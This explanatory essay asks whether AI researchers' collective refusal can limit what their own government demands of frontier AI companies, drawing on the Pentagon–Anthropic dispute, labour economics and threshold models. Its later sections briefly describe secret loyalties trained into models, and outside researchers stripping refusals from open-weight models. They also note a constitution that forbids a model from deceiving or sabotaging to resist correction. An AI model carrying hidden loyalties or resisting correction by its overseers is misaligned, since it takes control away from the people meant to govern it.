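# Can AI researchers' collective refusal limit what their own government demands?

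## What would it mean for AI researchers to check their own government?

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make pledges, or public promises about what they will and will not build, sell or allow. Many of the people who rely on these pledges live abroad. Each company has a home state, the country whose government has legal power over it and most of its staff. That government may be able to order the company to break a pledge, or penalise it until it does. A pledge is credible abroad only if people there have reason to expect the company to keep it under such pressure.

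One proposed remedy is collective refusal, in which several employees jointly decline to do certain work or threaten to leave if the company does it. The argument is that a government can give orders to a company but needs skilled people to carry them out, and in AI those people are few and can find other jobs. If they would refuse, a foreign government has a reason to believe the pledge beyond the company's own willingness to resist.

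Pledges have already come under this strain. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing the American company Anthropic to give up its red lines against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Defence officials objected to a private company dictating how the government may deploy AI, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. On 12 June a Commerce Department directive required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, or its sister model Fable to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). As a result, the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends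 mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after the directive.

Some companies have responded to this worry with legal promises. Microsoft told European governments that it would contest any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, in court if necessary, and that it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. But this does not commit Microsoft to disobey an order after its last appeal fails. When French senators questioned Anton Carniaux, general counsel of Microsoft France, he could not guarantee under oath that the company would never hand certain public-sector data to the US government without French consent, heise online's *Not sovereign* reported. He added that the situation had never arisen.

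### Staff as a third party

Staff refusal would become relevant once a company had run out of legal arguments against a government demand. Apple came close to that point in 2016, after a US court ordered it to weaken the security on a gunman's iPhone so that the FBI could read the contents. Apple told the court that the work would take six to ten engineers up to a month. The New York Times reporters John Markoff, Katie Benner and Brian X. Chen interviewed more than half a dozen current and former Apple employees for *Apple Encryption Engineers, if Ordered to Unlock iPhone, Might Resist* (2016) and learned that some engineers might balk at the work or quit. Employees already had a good idea who the six to ten would be. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped its request, so nobody found out whether the engineers would have refused or quit.

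Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied similar reasoning to AI. Belfield described the American dispute over military AI as a game among the government, company management and employees, in which any of the three could block a change by withholding agreement. Belfield suggested that officials and managers may have believed there were only two players. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, went further and argued that some AI workers are themselves geopolitical actors. Reis reasoned that states often gain more from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them, so some of the restraint has to come from the people who build the systems. Reis also noted signs that workers have resisted military projects less in recent years.

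Refusal can hold up an order that takes skilled labour, such as retraining a model to do surveillance work that it now declines. It can do little about an order to stop providing a service, because switching off access takes few people. Anthropic suspended Mythos and Fable for all users a day after the June directive. Staff are therefore better placed to protect a promise never to spy on a country's citizens than a promise never to cut off its service, which is what Microsoft promised Europe.

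### Five conditions

For the prospect of refusal to make a pledge credible abroad, five things have to hold at once.

1. The staff are hard to replace. If the company can hire equally good people within weeks, a refusal costs it little. Belfield took the very high salaries in the field as evidence that demand had outrun supply, and warned that a shift from research towards routine implementation would weaken the workers' hand.

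2. They act together. Colleagues can cover for one objector, and rivals can take the work that one company's staff turn down. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI made the second point in an open letter, which Fortune (2026) quoted: the strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

3. The company fears losing them more than it fears the government. Managers sit between two threats. Staff can take away the company's ability to make its next model; the state can take away customers, licences or money.

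4. The government cannot get the work done without them. It may be able to turn to a competitor. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms like those that Anthropic refused, according to Fortune (2026). It may also get hold of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them on its own computers.

5. A foreign government can see all this. Private reluctance reassures nobody abroad, and neither does a refusal inside a classified project that outsiders never hear about. (Economists study this problem under the name of signalling.)

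A pledge gains little if four of these hold and the fifth fails. The sections that follow test them against the record.

US policy already aims to reduce the government's dependence on any single supplier. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or prevent its use. Agencies must buy from several vendors and set up a reserve of AI talent from outside government. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, which the Council on Foreign Relations reads as covering companies that keep limiting government use. But agencies can grant waivers of up to a year where they need a supplier for national security, which suggests that some suppliers may be hard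 to replace. The memorandum's requirements apply to agencies and contractors, and don't oblige any individual engineer to do the work.

### What refusal looks like

The mildest form is a letter in which employees state an objection. In a petition, employees ask management for a particular decision and show how many people want it. For instance, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a coalition representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft urged those companies to turn down Pentagon demands for unrestricted use. Employees who sign a letter or petition keep working, but their signatures give the employer an idea of who might withhold their labour.

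Declining a task takes labour away. The employee stays and does other work, and the company has to find someone else for the task. Academics used a version of this in April 2018, when 50 of them pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre they believed was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. Belfield records that KAIST soon made clear it would not work on such weapons. In a work stoppage, employees stop all work for a time. Resignation removes a person's skill for good, but most large firms can absorb a single departure. A threat of mass departure is stronger still, because it puts the company's whole programme at risk while the employees are still there to bargain.

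How far up this scale researchers would go seems to depend on the work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers and found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Of everyone who opposed it, strongly or not, fewer than 1% said they would do nothing about it. But only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, so a government that asked for help with supply lines would meet little resistance. Answering a questionnaire also doesn't put anyone's job at risk. Belfield cites a small British survey about past conduct, in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally.

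### Protest and compulsion

A petition's chances can depend heavily on what the company is free to do. When employees protest against a contract that management wants but is free to decline, they have to persuade management, which can satisfy them by giving up the revenue. Google did so in June 2018, when it announced that it would not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract that about 3,000 employees had opposed.

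Apple's engineers, by contrast, already had their managers on their side, and the pressure came from a court. Apple's lawyers used the engineers' objections to argue that the order amounted to "conscription". If the engineers had walked out, Apple might have gained some leeway not to comply, or the court might have held the company in contempt, as Zillman (2016) explained in *Apple Engineers Might Refuse To Help Law Enforcement Unlock the iPhone*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a cryptography fellow at Stanford, thought daily penalties were more likely than contempt, according to Stanford CIS's notice of the Times article. A judge had already imposed a daily fine on Lavabit, an email service that did not give investigators its encryption keys. A company under a court order may therefore be penalized for what its staff refuse to do, and past successful protests are weak evidence of whether a refusal would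 survive such an order.

Much government pressure falls between an offer a company is free to refuse and an order. A company may decline a contract with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. But if declining also brings a supply chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier's product from certain government work, the company is being compelled by the threat of a penalty, even though no judge has ordered it to do anything.

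### Leaving, speaking up and movable wealth

The usual vocabulary for this kind of power comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can exit, by quitting or taking their business elsewhere, or use voice, by complaining from within in the hope of improving it. Hirschman wrote that voice ranges "from faint grumbling to violent protest" (quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*). It includes letters, petitions, declined tasks and stoppages. Resignation is exit, while a threat of mass departure is a form of voice that has force because people could leave.

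Resigning and resisting from within can also work against each other. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, observed that many reformers and revolutionaries emigrated from Europe in the nineteenth century, which made life easier for the governments they left. In Italy before the First World War, the socialist vote tended to be lower where emigration was higher. If the most scrupulous researchers at an AI company resign one at a time, the company could likewise end up with a staff that refuses nothing.

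In the same article, Hirschman traced the political hopes that people have placed in exit back to Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French philosopher. Montesquieu wrote about the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another place, which let merchants move wealth abroad without shipping coin. Persecuted Jews had used such bills to put their property beyond a ruler's reach, as Céline Spector notes in an article on Montesquieu. Montesquieu argued that once wealth could be moved this way, sudden seizures were no longer profitable, and rulers had "to govern with greater wisdom than they themselves might have intended." Adam Smith observed that capital is harder to tax than land because its owner can hide it or take it to another country. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot applied the idea to people, predicting that the chance of escaping to America would oblige European governments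 to be just.

AI researchers resemble movable wealth in some of the ways that mattered to these writers. A government can seize a company's chips and model weights, but not its engineers' skills. Researchers' effort is also hard to inspect, much as Smith said of capital. An official can more easily check that a researcher is at work than that the researcher is trying. Hirschman thought the "brain drain" of skilled people had more in common with capital flight than with mass migration.

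The likeness to Montesquieu's merchant weakens when a researcher only changes employers. The merchant sent money to another sovereign's territory, while an engineer who moves from one Californian company to another remains under the same government. Only emigration fits the old argument, and Hirschman judged capital flight much less effective in the largest and most powerful countries, whose capitalists feel they have nowhere else to go. He expected them to turn to voice instead. American AI researchers are in a similar position, since, as Reis points out, the most powerful models come from the United States.

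A departing researcher leaves the trained model behind, and whoever has the weights and enough computing power can keep running it. The government loses future improvements, but it may not notice the loss for months. Smith, by contrast, expected capital that left a country to end the industry it had maintained there.

States can also stop people from leaving more easily than they can stop bills of exchange. Hirschman compared two countries that lost alarming numbers of citizens in the 1950s. Ireland adopted a plan in 1958 to develop its economy and give people a reason to stay, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Montesquieu and Turgot were counting on something like the Irish response. The American directive of June 2026 showed that a government was willing to separate a company from some of its own foreign staff to control a model, though it did not stop anyone from leaving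 the country.

Motive may be the largest difference. The merchant moved money to protect it, needed no allies, and restrained the ruler without having to intend it. A researcher who refuses an order takes a personal risk to benefit other people, many of them foreigners, and achieves little unless colleagues also refuse, though some of them will think the government is right.

Hirschman was less optimistic than Montesquieu about where such power leads. In the twentieth century he saw the rich move capital abroad to resist reforms meant to tax their privileges or spread the gains of growth, and he called the practice a serious menace to capitalism's ability to reform itself. Similarly, researchers' refusal might stop an illegal surveillance programme, but it might equally stop a weapon that an elected legislature had voted to build.

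## How hard are leading AI researchers to replace?

Few people have led the training of a very large AI model, because few companies own enough chips to try. A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on China's job market, estimated that about 200 people in China had done so. A personnel manager at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recalled that its 2024 list of core researchers to recruit had a few hundred names. Both figures are guesses, and headhunters profit when talent seems scarce.

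Leading AI researchers have experience that nobody has fully written down. Researchers in China call it the recipe. It covers how large to make a model, what mix of data to train it on, and which promising ideas have already failed. One complete training experiment can use tens of millions of yuan of computing power, so a researcher who can rule out a bad one in advance may save a company several times their salary.

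### Pay and turnover

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns around $50,000 a year, a typical researcher at a frontier company about $1 million, and a star more than $30 million. In July 2025, news outlets reported that Meta was offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to the commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann of Anthropic confirmed that Meta was making offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size.

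High pay has not kept researchers from leaving. Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures that 宁 cites. Meta therefore replaced almost all of them, and its managers must by now regard losing a research scientist as routine. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and their median tenure was 0.8 years, probably because so many had just arrived.

Some researchers are harder to replace. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, co-lead of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* attributed the wave of exits to aggressive poaching, frustration at falling behind, and a rush to join companies before they went public. Google had paid some staff large bonuses to stay.

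Researchers change jobs so often that a threat to quit is believable. But when dozens of people leave for money, management can easily attribute a principled resignation to the same motive.

AI specialists in China are changing employers too. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's big internet companies in a year, and that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team, about 30 of them for its rival Tencent. A recruiter quoted there says only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to invest heavily in training models from scratch. Specialists in that work therefore have few possible employers at home.

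A researcher's outside option, their best alternative if they leave, is also weaker than the pay figures suggest. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) points out that training one frontier-sized model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes founders dependent on investors and cloud providers. Some contracts impose garden leave, during which the old employer keeps paying someone who has resigned but bars them from working for anyone else. The forecasting firm FutureSearch expects garden leave of six to twelve months to delay many senior researchers' moves. The old employer still loses the person's work, but rivals don't get it until the person's knowledge is less current.

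Researchers who object on principle to the Pentagon's terms have even fewer employers to choose from. In April 2026 Google joined the companies accepting those terms, which left Anthropic as the only frontier company in the country that had not. A Google researcher who objected could still move to Anthropic. If Anthropic had also accepted, researchers there who objected would have had to leave frontier AI or the country to avoid working under such a deal.

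### Visas and offers from abroad

American AI companies depend heavily on people born elsewhere. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study which found that 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) reports that a leaked list suggested half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one Chinese degree. These figures don't measure how many still need a visa, and some of these people have long since become permanent residents or citizens.

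Researchers who need a work visa most commonly use the H-1B, which an employer must sponsor. A holder who quits has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Resigning can therefore mean losing their home and their child's place at school as well as their salary.

How much visa sponsorship discourages a researcher from leaving depends on how they would leave. A leading researcher with an offer from a rival can transfer the sponsorship and lose little, but one who walks out with colleagues and has no job arranged takes a far greater risk. The researcher may also be refusing a demand from the same government that issues their visa, a concern American colleagues don't have.

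In 2025 President Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions. Employers had previously paid $2,000 to $5,000, according to the EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*. The new fee matters little to a company that pays researchers millions, but it will matter to the universities and charities where somebody leaving the industry on principle might want to work.

A researcher with an offer from another country no longer needs a second American company to hire them, and the home state loses its hold over where they live. Such offers have become more plausible. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, examined where top researchers train and work, based on who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. The share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4%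 to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Ma attributed the shift to both push and pull in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The pull comes from strong Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Much of the push comes from Washington. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* lists funding cuts, stricter immigration policy and suspicion of foreign scientists.

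These counts of conference authors may miss many of the people whose refusal would matter most, because frontier companies publish little of their most valuable work. The shift in them came largely from Chinese graduates who never left China. Among conference authors with a first degree from China, 69% were working there in 2025, up from 57% in 2022.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the country six years later, ten had gone back to China and three had moved elsewhere. Hardly anyone without Chinese roots moves to China. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*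 (2026). Europe might suit an American dissenter better, but Ma and Yang find that it is struggling to compete for talent.

Only a minority of staff, mostly Chinese-born, can therefore realistically threaten to emigrate, and few of them have done so. This may also be the threat that most worries Washington, which regards China as its main competitor in AI.

### Why a few people hold most of the power

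Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 after campaigning against its Pentagon contract, thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. Turner thought that losing ten people who were hard to replace might change the company's mind, and that losing Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, might be enough on its own.

The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect," in which small differences in ability lead to huge differences in pay. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and several less able people can't do the same job together. Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches all its users at once, close to a billion in ChatGPT's case. Computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run, so extra researchers can't make up for poor choices about what to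 try.

Suppose a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something from two, and the best researcher from three. Hiring more very good researchers adds little, because they tend to learn from the same two.

But the same reasoning implies that differences in pay exaggerate differences in skill. A researcher who earns thirty times a colleague's salary may be only slightly better. That slight edge is worth a fortune to a company racing its rivals, but a government that wants an existing model adapted for surveillance can manage with the second-best person. Top researchers therefore have much less leverage over whether the government gets that tool than over what their employer can achieve.

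宁 argues that companies set top salaries by asking how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. Part of the salary is therefore insurance against that loss, and the premium goes to whichever skill is the bottleneck at the time. A researcher who leaves for a rival does more damage to the company than one who leaves to teach. Someone who quits over military work may well prefer teaching, so the company will take the threat to quit less seriously.

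### What happens when science loses its people

Historical losses of scientists can help check Turner's judgement. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. In the Second World War, Allied bombs wrecked some departments and spared others. Because neither the dismissals nor the bombing had much to do with how well a department's research was going, Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, could use them to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings and equipment.

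When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the departments differed) and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than the average dismissal. *War and Science in Ukraine* similarly finds that the loss of people accounts for most of the fall in Ukrainian research since Russia's invasion.

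Waldinger's result supports the claim that good researchers are slow to replace, but it doesn't show that they matter more than hardware in AI. German physicists in the 1930s needed far less equipment than AI researchers do now, and a frontier company that lost its chips would stop work at once, however brilliant its staff.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied individual losses. They identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and traced 5,267 pairings of one of these stars with a surviving co-author. Sudden death makes a useful natural experiment because nobody can prepare for it. They matched each co-author who had lost a star with a similar scientist whose star collaborator was still alive, and compared the two over time.

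After a star scientist died, the surviving collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The output of those working on the topics closest to the star's fell by about 12%. Working in the same building as the star made no difference, and neither did the star's connections to the people who award grants. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the survivors had lost a source of ideas. They also found that output fell more after the deaths of the most heavily cited stars, and inferred that the death of a "humdrum" collaborator would not have a comparable effect.

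The research supports Turner's ranking of stars above ordinary staff, but it gives less support to the idea that one departure could force a company to give in. The average star had 47 co-authors, and losing 5 to 8% of their combined output is like losing the work of about two to four of them. Add the star's own output, and the loss is serious but survivable. The damage also built up slowly and became statistically clear only after three or four years, by which time a dispute with the government would be long over. Azoulay and colleagues suspected that as one circle of researchers shrinks, another may slowly grow to take its place.

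A resignation would do more harm than these figures imply, because AI companies work faster than medical schools and a researcher who leaves, unlike one who dies, strengthens a competitor. Google's experience suggests the opposite. One of its engineers traced its troubles to a failure to prioritise coding in the summer of 2025, long before Shazeer and Jumper left, so their departure can't explain all of them. Google still released Gemini 4 in the autumn after Dean left in August.

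Turner's figure of ten may be sounder than the figure of one. A company with many top researchers can lose one and still have others with similar judgement. But if ten leave together and they are most of that group, few remain to cover for them, and the loss could be much more than ten times that of losing one.

### The company's choice

A company caught between its staff and its government can be thought of as siding with its staff only if it expects to lose more from their leaving than from defying the government.

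The expected cost of departures is the sum, across everyone who might leave, of the chance that each person leaves because the company complied multiplied by what the company would lose if they did. The cost of defiance is the revenue the company gives up, plus the chance of a penalty multiplied by the size of that penalty.

The following figures are invented. Ten star researchers and 100 engineers say they will leave if their company signs a military contract. Losing a star would cost the company $400 million in delayed models and lost business, and losing an engineer would cost $3 million in recruitment and disruption. Management thinks there is a 25% chance that each of them means it. The expected loss is then $1 billion from the stars and $75 million from the engineers, or $1.075 billion in total.

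Refusing, on the other hand, would lose the company the $200 million contract. Management also sees a 50% chance that the government would respond with a supply chain risk designation, which would drive away $3 billion of business. The expected cost of refusing is therefore $1.7 billion, and the company signs.

| Change to the invented example | Expected cost of departures | Expected cost of defiance | Company sides with |
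|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.075bn | $1.7bn | Government |
| 100 more engineers join | $1.15bn | $1.7bn | Government |
| Ten more stars join | $2.075bn | $1.7bn | Staff |
| Chance that each person leaves rises to 50% | $2.15bn | $1.7bn | Staff |
| Chance of the designation falls to 20% | $1.075bn | $0.8bn | Staff |

Doubling the number of star researchers reverses the decision, while doubling the number of engineers barely changes the total. The stars could also reverse the decision without recruiting anyone, by convincing management that they are serious. A court could have the same effect if it made the penalty less likely to stand. Staff may therefore gain as much by helping their employer fight a designation as by collecting signatures.

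Real companies face complications that this calculation leaves out. Some employees want to do military work and might leave if the company refused it, so management should subtract them from the number who would leave if it agreed. Other researchers may stay because they could lose a fortune in unvested shares by leaving a company that is about to go public. Timing also matters, because managers under pressure tend to give more weight to what happens first. A designation takes customers away within weeks, whereas the loss of a researcher may not show until the model after next.

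The size of the penalty matters most. If the government could lawfully put the company out of business, no plausible number of resignations would outweigh that. Managers with strong convictions might still refuse, but the staff's threat to resign would not be the deciding factor.

### When models do the research

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. This weakens staff because it makes each departing engineer easier to replace and reduces the number of willing people a company needs to carry out an order. With software agents to write and test the code, one or two engineers might manage a job like the one for which Apple expected to need six to ten, and a company can usually find that many who are willing.

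Belfield warned in 2020 that a shift towards routine implementation would weaken AI workers' position. This is now happening to those whose work is mainly implementation. Whether it also happens to leading researchers depends on what limits progress once code is easy to produce.

One view is that human judgement becomes the valuable part of research when models can propose and program far more experiments than there is computing power to run, because someone must choose which few to run. Epoch AI expects researchers with deep intuition and management experience to become more productive and better paid as they shift to supervising "an army of Claudes". Even $100 million a year might not be enough to hire one. On this view, the remaining experts may matter more for a time, because so much machine labour depends on their decisions.

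On another view, AI progress is limited mainly by computing power, and leading researchers are easier to replace than their pay implies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how innovations spread through gossip, job changes and published results. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. If rivals can rebuild a breakthrough from limited public information, a company that still has its chips, records and most of its staff can presumably recover from losing the researchers who made it.

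Both views may be right at different times. Researchers' judgement is valuable while models lack it, and companies are trying hard to train models that have it. Each success reduces what a company loses when a star leaves. In the invented example, halving that loss to $200 million per star cuts the expected cost of departures to $575 million. The company would then obey the government even if the chance of a designation were only 20%, a case the staff had won before.

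*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument beyond companies. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and the fear that soldiers will refuse to fire or officials will refuse to process the papers restrains leaders. AI systems that can do this work would remove the need for that cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems built to be loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden in a model during training, and a small group gaining sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

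AI companies face the same problem early, because AI research is among the first kinds of skilled work that their models take over. A head of government or chief executive with a few loyal experts could direct automated researchers to build something that most of the staff would have refused to work on, and those staff might never find out.

Even if experts gain importance before they lose it, that only partly helps them refuse collectively. A smaller group of indispensable people can agree to refuse more easily than a workforce of thousands. But a government can also hire, watch or frighten a smaller group more easily, and it needs to win over fewer of them.

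### Models that decline

A model trained to refuse certain orders could replace some of the restraint that human staff once supplied. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, adopts this idea. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's help, and it asks Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

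Refusal by an AI model works better than a staff revolt in one respect. Every copy of the model has the same training, so there are no colleagues to persuade, and the model has no visa or mortgage at risk. It can't resign to join a competitor, but it doesn't need to, because the work stops wherever the model declines it.

Yet the people who train a model can retrain it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows it to object openly but forbids it to use deception or sabotage to resist correction by the company. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

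A government that dislikes a model's refusals can therefore ask for a different model, and the Pentagon appears to have done so. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, in which OpenAI was to supply models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but retracted this within hours. The Pentagon says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. A later version of the agreement, signed on 27 February, has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all its text.

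On either account the military wanted such a model, and on OpenAI's account the company was able to reject the wording. Some critics of military AI also dislike companies having that power. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. But Khlaaf also worried that private companies were making decisions about warfare that states should make, including which guardrails should constrain a military.

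Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, so for now whether they stay in place still depends partly on the staff who would have to remove them. But it takes far less skill than building the model did. Outside researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from models with downloadable weights, using a small amount of extra training. A government that held a frontier model's weights could do the same with a few competent engineers and would not need leading researchers.

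## How do separate objections become a joint refusal?

A star researcher's threat to leave is most effective when several others would leave too, so each of them has to guess what the rest will do. The company can dismiss a lone objector and hand the task to a colleague, but it can hardly dismiss fifty people who refuse. Dozens of people may therefore share an objection while each waits for someone else to refuse first.

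The same difficulty arises between companies, because when staff persuade one company to decline a contract, a rival can sign it. This worry motivated "We Will Not Be Divided", the joint letter that staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed in 2026.

### The threshold model

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that small differences between people can greatly change what a group does. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes too. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must have joined before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have acted, while someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has.

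Suppose a company has accepted a surveillance contract, and ten of its researchers will each refuse to work on it once enough of the others have refused. The number required ranges from 0 for the first researcher to 9 for the tenth. The first refuses unprompted, which is enough for the second to refuse. Those two refusals are enough for the third, and the chain continues until all ten have refused.

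If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still refuses, but the other nine keep working because none of them will refuse after seeing only one refusal. The average threshold rises from 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of refusals falls from ten to one.

The two groups have almost identical views, although an outsider would probably conclude that the first was full of dissidents and that the second was loyal apart from one crank. A manager might therefore be able to prevent a refusal by moving one sympathetic person to another project, without changing many minds.

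The second group is also closer to refusing than it looks, because if any one of the nine joined the first researcher, for whatever reason, the rest would follow. Organisers have several ways to get one of them to join.

One way to turn separate objections into a joint refusal is to make refusals visible. A chain of refusals can stop because people don't know that a colleague has already said no. They can find out from a public list of signatures, but their employer can also use the list to identify whom to punish.

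People can also make a conditional pledge, in which each person promises to refuse only if enough others promise the same. A trusted outsider can hold the names and release them once enough people have signed. In the second group, five of the ten have thresholds of 4 or lower, so all five would sign a pledge that took effect at five signatures. Once they had refused, the others would join one by one. But nobody can enforce such a promise, and people may back out when their names become public.

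Well-known signers help because colleagues give their signatures more weight. Granovetter considered a version of his threshold model in which people count a friend's action more heavily than a stranger's, and the same can apply to a respected scientist's.

| Ten researchers | Number who refuse |
|---|---|
| Thresholds of 0 to 9, every refusal visible | 10 |
| Thresholds of 0 to 9, but the second person refuses without colleagues finding out | 2 |
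| Thresholds of 0 to 9, but the person with a threshold of 3 has quietly taken another job | 3 |
| Second person's threshold raised to 2 | 1 |
| Second person's threshold raised to 2, but colleagues count the first refuser as two people | 10 |
| Second person's threshold raised to 2, with a pledge that takes effect at five signatures | 10 |

Alex Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind lacked senior support of this kind. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) says the campaign began with Google's sales of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security and widened into an attempt to stop an unrestricted military AI deal. Turner worked on it for months and watched "powerful ethicists and institutions choose silence". When the people best known for caring about an issue say nothing, junior colleagues may conclude that the cause is hopeless or that speaking up is dangerous.

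Thresholds depend partly on what people stand to lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher would lose $4 million in unvested shares if dismissed, and would accept an expected loss of up to $500,000 to follow their conscience. Staff believe there is a 50% chance that management will dismiss one refuser, picked at random, to frighten the others. A researcher who refuses alone has an expected loss of $2 million. If three others also refuse, the researcher's risk of dismissal falls to 12.5% and the expected loss to $500,000, so the threshold is 3.

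If the shares double in value, as they might before a company goes public, the threshold rises from 3 to 7. If instead a change in law halves the chance of dismissal, the threshold falls from 3 to 1. Pay and legal protection can therefore determine whether a refusal spreads, even when nobody's opinion of the contract changes.

Real employees don't count other refusers so exactly, and their employer reacts while the refusal is still spreading. It might offer a concession that satisfies the moderates and leaves the first few refusers exposed.

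### A boycott across borders

The KAIST boycott of 2018 was also conditional, but the condition concerned the university's behaviour. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organised the boycott letter, which had about 50 signatories from about 30 countries. They objected to a research centre that KAIST had opened that February with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. They said they would not visit the university, host its staff or join its research projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

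KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing such weapons. Walsh and the others called off the boycott in less than a week.

Boycotting KAIST was easier than refusing an employer. The signatories announced the boycott together, so nobody had to go first. None of them worked for KAIST, and each gave up only some possible collaborations. They asked for one specific assurance, which KAIST could give without closing the centre or ending its partnership with Hanwha. South Korea's government had not ordered the university to build anything, so Shin did not have to choose between foreign academics and the state.

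The result is also hard to measure. If KAIST never planned to build such weapons, the boycott won a public promise but did not change the centre's work. The signatories could not inspect that work afterwards. Still, researchers in many countries quickly agreed on a common position, and a university that depended on its international reputation answered them within days.

### What AI professionals say they would refuse

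A refusal could start more easily at an AI company where more people object strongly. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed American AI professionals for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020). Most respondents felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and only 7% felt extremely negative. Respondents felt more positive about humanitarian projects than battlefield ones.

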